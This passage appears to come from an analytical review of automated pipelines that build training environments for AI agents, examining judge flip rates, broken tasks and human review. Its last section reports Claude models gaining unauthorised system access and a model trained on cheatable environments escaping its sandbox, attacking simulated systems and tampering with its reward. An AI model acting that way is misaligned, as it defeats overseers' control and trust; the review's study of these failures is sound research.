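If generated code fails to run, GPT-5 receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. The pipeline tolerates errors in up to 10% of the database tables or sample records. If too many errors remain after the last try, it keeps the best version, so a failed check doesn't remove the environment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these repairs address crashes but not deeper logical faults.

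Wang and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 audit 100 of the environments. It found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks blocked. Many bugs affect only unusual inputs, but a blocked task is unsolvable. In training, each of three agents of different sizes failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If the audit estimates also hold for the training tasks, about half of the tasks an agent never solved could be blocked.

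The pipeline has no judge of interestingness, but the researchers measured the diversity of its environments. As the collection grew, the average difference between the environments' embeddings stayed stable and the number of topics kept rising. A search for structurally similar functions found no duplicates between environments, and the names of the tools barely overlapped. These measures can still miss redundancy in what an agent has to learn. A published random sample of 100 applications includes "PawSitter Network & Booking Hub", "SitBuddy Pet Sitting & Home Visit Marketplace" and "WalkLoop Pet Sitting Network". An agent that has learned to book a pet sitter in one of these may have little to learn from the other two.

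The training results provide better evidence that variety helped. After training on 526 environments, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, one of the outside benchmarks, which tests calling software functions. A smaller model got much worse after training on 10 environments, improved with 100, and improved further with 526.

### What the flip rates mean

AWM's most important judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. GPT-5 reads the transcript and the verification code's results, then classifies the attempt as completed, partially completed, an agent error or an environment error. A completed attempt gets a reward of 1, and a partially completed one gets 0.1.

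One published case shows why the judge needs to see both the transcript and the database state. An agent had to add a session to an existing event, but after a tool error it created a duplicate event and added the session to that. Every later tool call succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the database showed that the original event had not changed.

Wang and colleagues tested the judge's reliability by having three models each judge the same 100 attempts from training five times. An attempt counts as flipped if at least one of a model's five verdicts differs from the majority. The table classifies verdicts simply as completed or not completed.

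| Judge | Pairs of verdicts that agree | Attempts with a flip | Single verdicts that differ from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5% | 9.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8% | 18.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.1% | 23.7% | 7.2% |

The last column follows from the other two. With five verdicts per attempt, the share of odd verdicts is

D − F/5

where D is the share of pairs that disagree and F is the flip rate. For GPT-5.1, this is 4.5% − 9.2%/5 ≈ 2.7%. Training uses one verdict per attempt, so a flip rate of 9.2% means that chance alters about 2.7% of the rewards, not 9.2%.

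Even a few random errors can matter, though, because the training scores each attempt relative to the others on the same task. The agent tries each task 16 times, and each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. If the judge wrongly passes one of them, that attempt gets a weight of √15 ≈ 3.9, while a correct success on a task the agent solves half the time gets a weight of only 1. Such mistakes should be rare on clear failures, because random errors are more likely on ambiguous attempts.

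Consistent errors are a greater danger, and flip rates don't measure them. A judge that always accepted an agent's false claim of success would have a flip rate of zero, and the agent would learn to make such claims. Wang and colleagues argue that high agreement across models shows that the judge captures genuine completion. But the published figures only compare each model's verdicts with one another, not with those of another model or a person. In addition, the study tested GPT-5.1, but the rewards in training came from GPT-5.

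AWM includes a controlled comparison of agents trained with a language model judge that saw only the transcript, with verification code alone, and with the two combined. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the BFCLv3 scores were 55.5, 60.0 and 65.9. The combination did best or tied for best on every benchmark at all three model sizes. Neither method alone was reliably better than the other, since training the largest model with the transcript-only judge gave higher scores than training it with the code on every benchmark. This is good evidence for giving a reward judge access to the environment's state, but it doesn't test task selection.

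### General Agent

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent, GLM-5.1, writes tasks and another, GPT-5-mini, attempts them. GLM-5.1 revises its tasks until they pass, but unlike the generators that are rewarded for difficulty, it doesn't train on the results.

Each family of tasks, such as booking treatments at a spa, has its own database and tools. The writer starts with an easy task, then makes up to four harder versions by adding conditions, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes, or by enlarging the database. It also writes a correct solution and a verification function for every task. The function must return 0 on the initial database and 1 after the system replays the solution.

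This check rejects tasks that are already complete at the start, and it guarantees that at least one sequence of actions earns the reward. It doesn't guarantee that the reward matches the instruction, because the same model wrote the instruction, the solution and the function. In the published spa example, the article describes a budget limit of $195, but the customer's message gives $200. This may be only a slip in the article, but if the verification function used the lower limit, an agent that spent $198 would follow the instruction and still fail. Replaying a cheaper solution would not reveal the problem.

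GPT-5-mini then attempts each task 20 times. The easiest version must have a success rate of at least 80%, and the target for each harder version is 20 percentage points lower, down to 0–20% for the hardest. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate, so a task with a true success rate of 50% would fall outside the 40–60% band about a quarter of the time. Success rates in the finished collection are also above the targets. GPT-5-mini averaged 25.1% on the hardest versions, so the pipeline must have accepted some tasks outside the band.

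A suitable success rate also doesn't show why a task is hard. In the hardest spa task, a pregnant customer asks for a gentle massage. Most failed attempts book the "Prenatal Massage", which the database lists as medium pressure. The accepted answer is the "Couples Massage", which has light pressure. Prime Intellect attributes these failures to models relying on general knowledge instead of the data. But a human receptionist might also hesitate to book a couples massage for one person, so part of the difficulty may come from a debatable answer.

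The pipeline produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains, with more than 1,000 writing agents running in parallel "with barely any supervision". Five versions in every domain would have made 5,200 tasks, so some domains probably don't have all five. Prime Intellect doesn't report how many drafts failed. The tasks suit some agents better than others. GLM-5.1 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at even the hardest versions, and the developers conclude that it has little left to learn from them.

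In an early training run, another model's average reward on these tasks rose from 30% to about 70%. This shows that the tasks are learnable, but not that the skills carry over to other tasks. In a separate experiment, a model that imitated GLM-5.1's transcripts improved from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCLv3. That model had no earlier training in following instructions or calling tools, so learning the format could account for much of the gain. Neither experiment compares tasks that passed the difficulty check with tasks that failed it.

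### AutoEnv

AutoEnv publishes the most complete rejection counts of the four. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, had Claude Sonnet 4 turn 100 written themes into game-like environments. Each environment then went through three checks:

| Check | Environments entering | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| An agent plays briefly without a crash | 100 | 10 |
| The code generates valid levels with reachable goals | 90 | 3 |
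| A weaker model doesn't consistently outscore a stronger one | 87 | 22 |

The last check compares GPT-4o-mini with the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently scores higher, the rewards probably don't measure skill. This is an easy way to detect some faulty rewards without reading code, but it can miss others. A random reward could pass because neither model would consistently win, and a degenerate reward could pass if the stronger model exploited it better. An impossible environment could also pass, because both models would score zero. In a later experiment, all three models scored zero on one memory-matching game in the final collection, whatever learning method the researchers tried. The game may simply be very hard, but comparing models can't rule out a fault.

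A person reviewed 25 of the themes before any code was written, pointing out vague or conflicting rules, and a language model then rewrote the themes. Of the 25 environments built from these themes, 80% passed all the checks, compared with 60% of the other 75. The difference is plausible but falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The reviewer also missed some contradictions. In a reviewed theme about moving between dream rooms, every room has one to three doors, yet the game ends if the agent enters a room with no exits.

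Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of the 65 surviving environments for variety and suitable difficulty. They used these to compare ways of improving an agent's prompt or code, but did not test whether the rejected environments would have been worse for learning.

### The four pipelines compared

| Pipeline | What is judged | Judge | Evidence | Share rejected | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
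| SIMA 2 | Attempts | Gemini | Video | Not reported | People's preferences shaped the scoring prompt |
| AWM, building | Application ideas and code | Language model, embedding filter and code tests | Descriptions and error messages | Not reported | Some bugs inspected after the build |
| AWM, training | Attempts | GPT-5 | Transcript and database changes | Does not apply | No sampling of verdicts described |
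| General Agent | Tasks | Replay test and GPT-5-mini's success rate | Correct solution and 20 attempts | Not reported | "Barely any supervision" |
| AutoEnv | Environments | Code tests and two models as players | Trial runs, levels and rewards | 35% | Review of 25 themes before coding |

None of the four reports gives an error rate from people checking a random sample of accepted tasks, or compares the agent with a second one trained on an unfiltered collection. GRADUS, the tool-use pipeline, is one of the few projects that measured the effect of removing verification. Comparing filtered and unfiltered tasks need not be expensive. Prime Intellect's writer revises tasks until they reach the target band, so training one agent on the first drafts and another on the accepted versions would test the difficulty check directly.

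### Human review in production training

Laboratories publish much less about the environments they use to train commercial models. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek described a pipeline for thousands of environments but released neither the pipeline nor the environments, so outsiders can't audit them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes review in unusual detail. The company published it after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

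Anthropic uses automated monitors to review all its training environments before and during training, and people decide what to do about those the monitors flag. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of them for problems including degenerate rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors, and returned those environments to training only after they had been repaired and had passed a new review.

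Some human reviewers also made mistakes, dismissing correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. In Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also confirmed that some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Its account doesn't include the number of environments, the share of warnings that reviewers dismissed, or an error rate for environments that the monitors passed.

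Anthropic also tested what faulty environments can do to a model. It trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments where monitoring or quality review had found that an agent could cheat. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted computing environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models behaved as badly.

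Unsolvable tasks made the cheating more likely. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the trained model cheated 37% of the time in one comparison and 97% of the time when the task was impossible. An unsolvable task wastes computing, and if its success check can be fooled, it also reinforces cheating, because no other behaviour earns a reward.

The experiment is the closest published equivalent to training without a reviewer, but all 80 of its environments were faulty. It shows that concentrated faults can cause serious harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm the review prevented in the ordinary mixture, where most environments had not been flagged.
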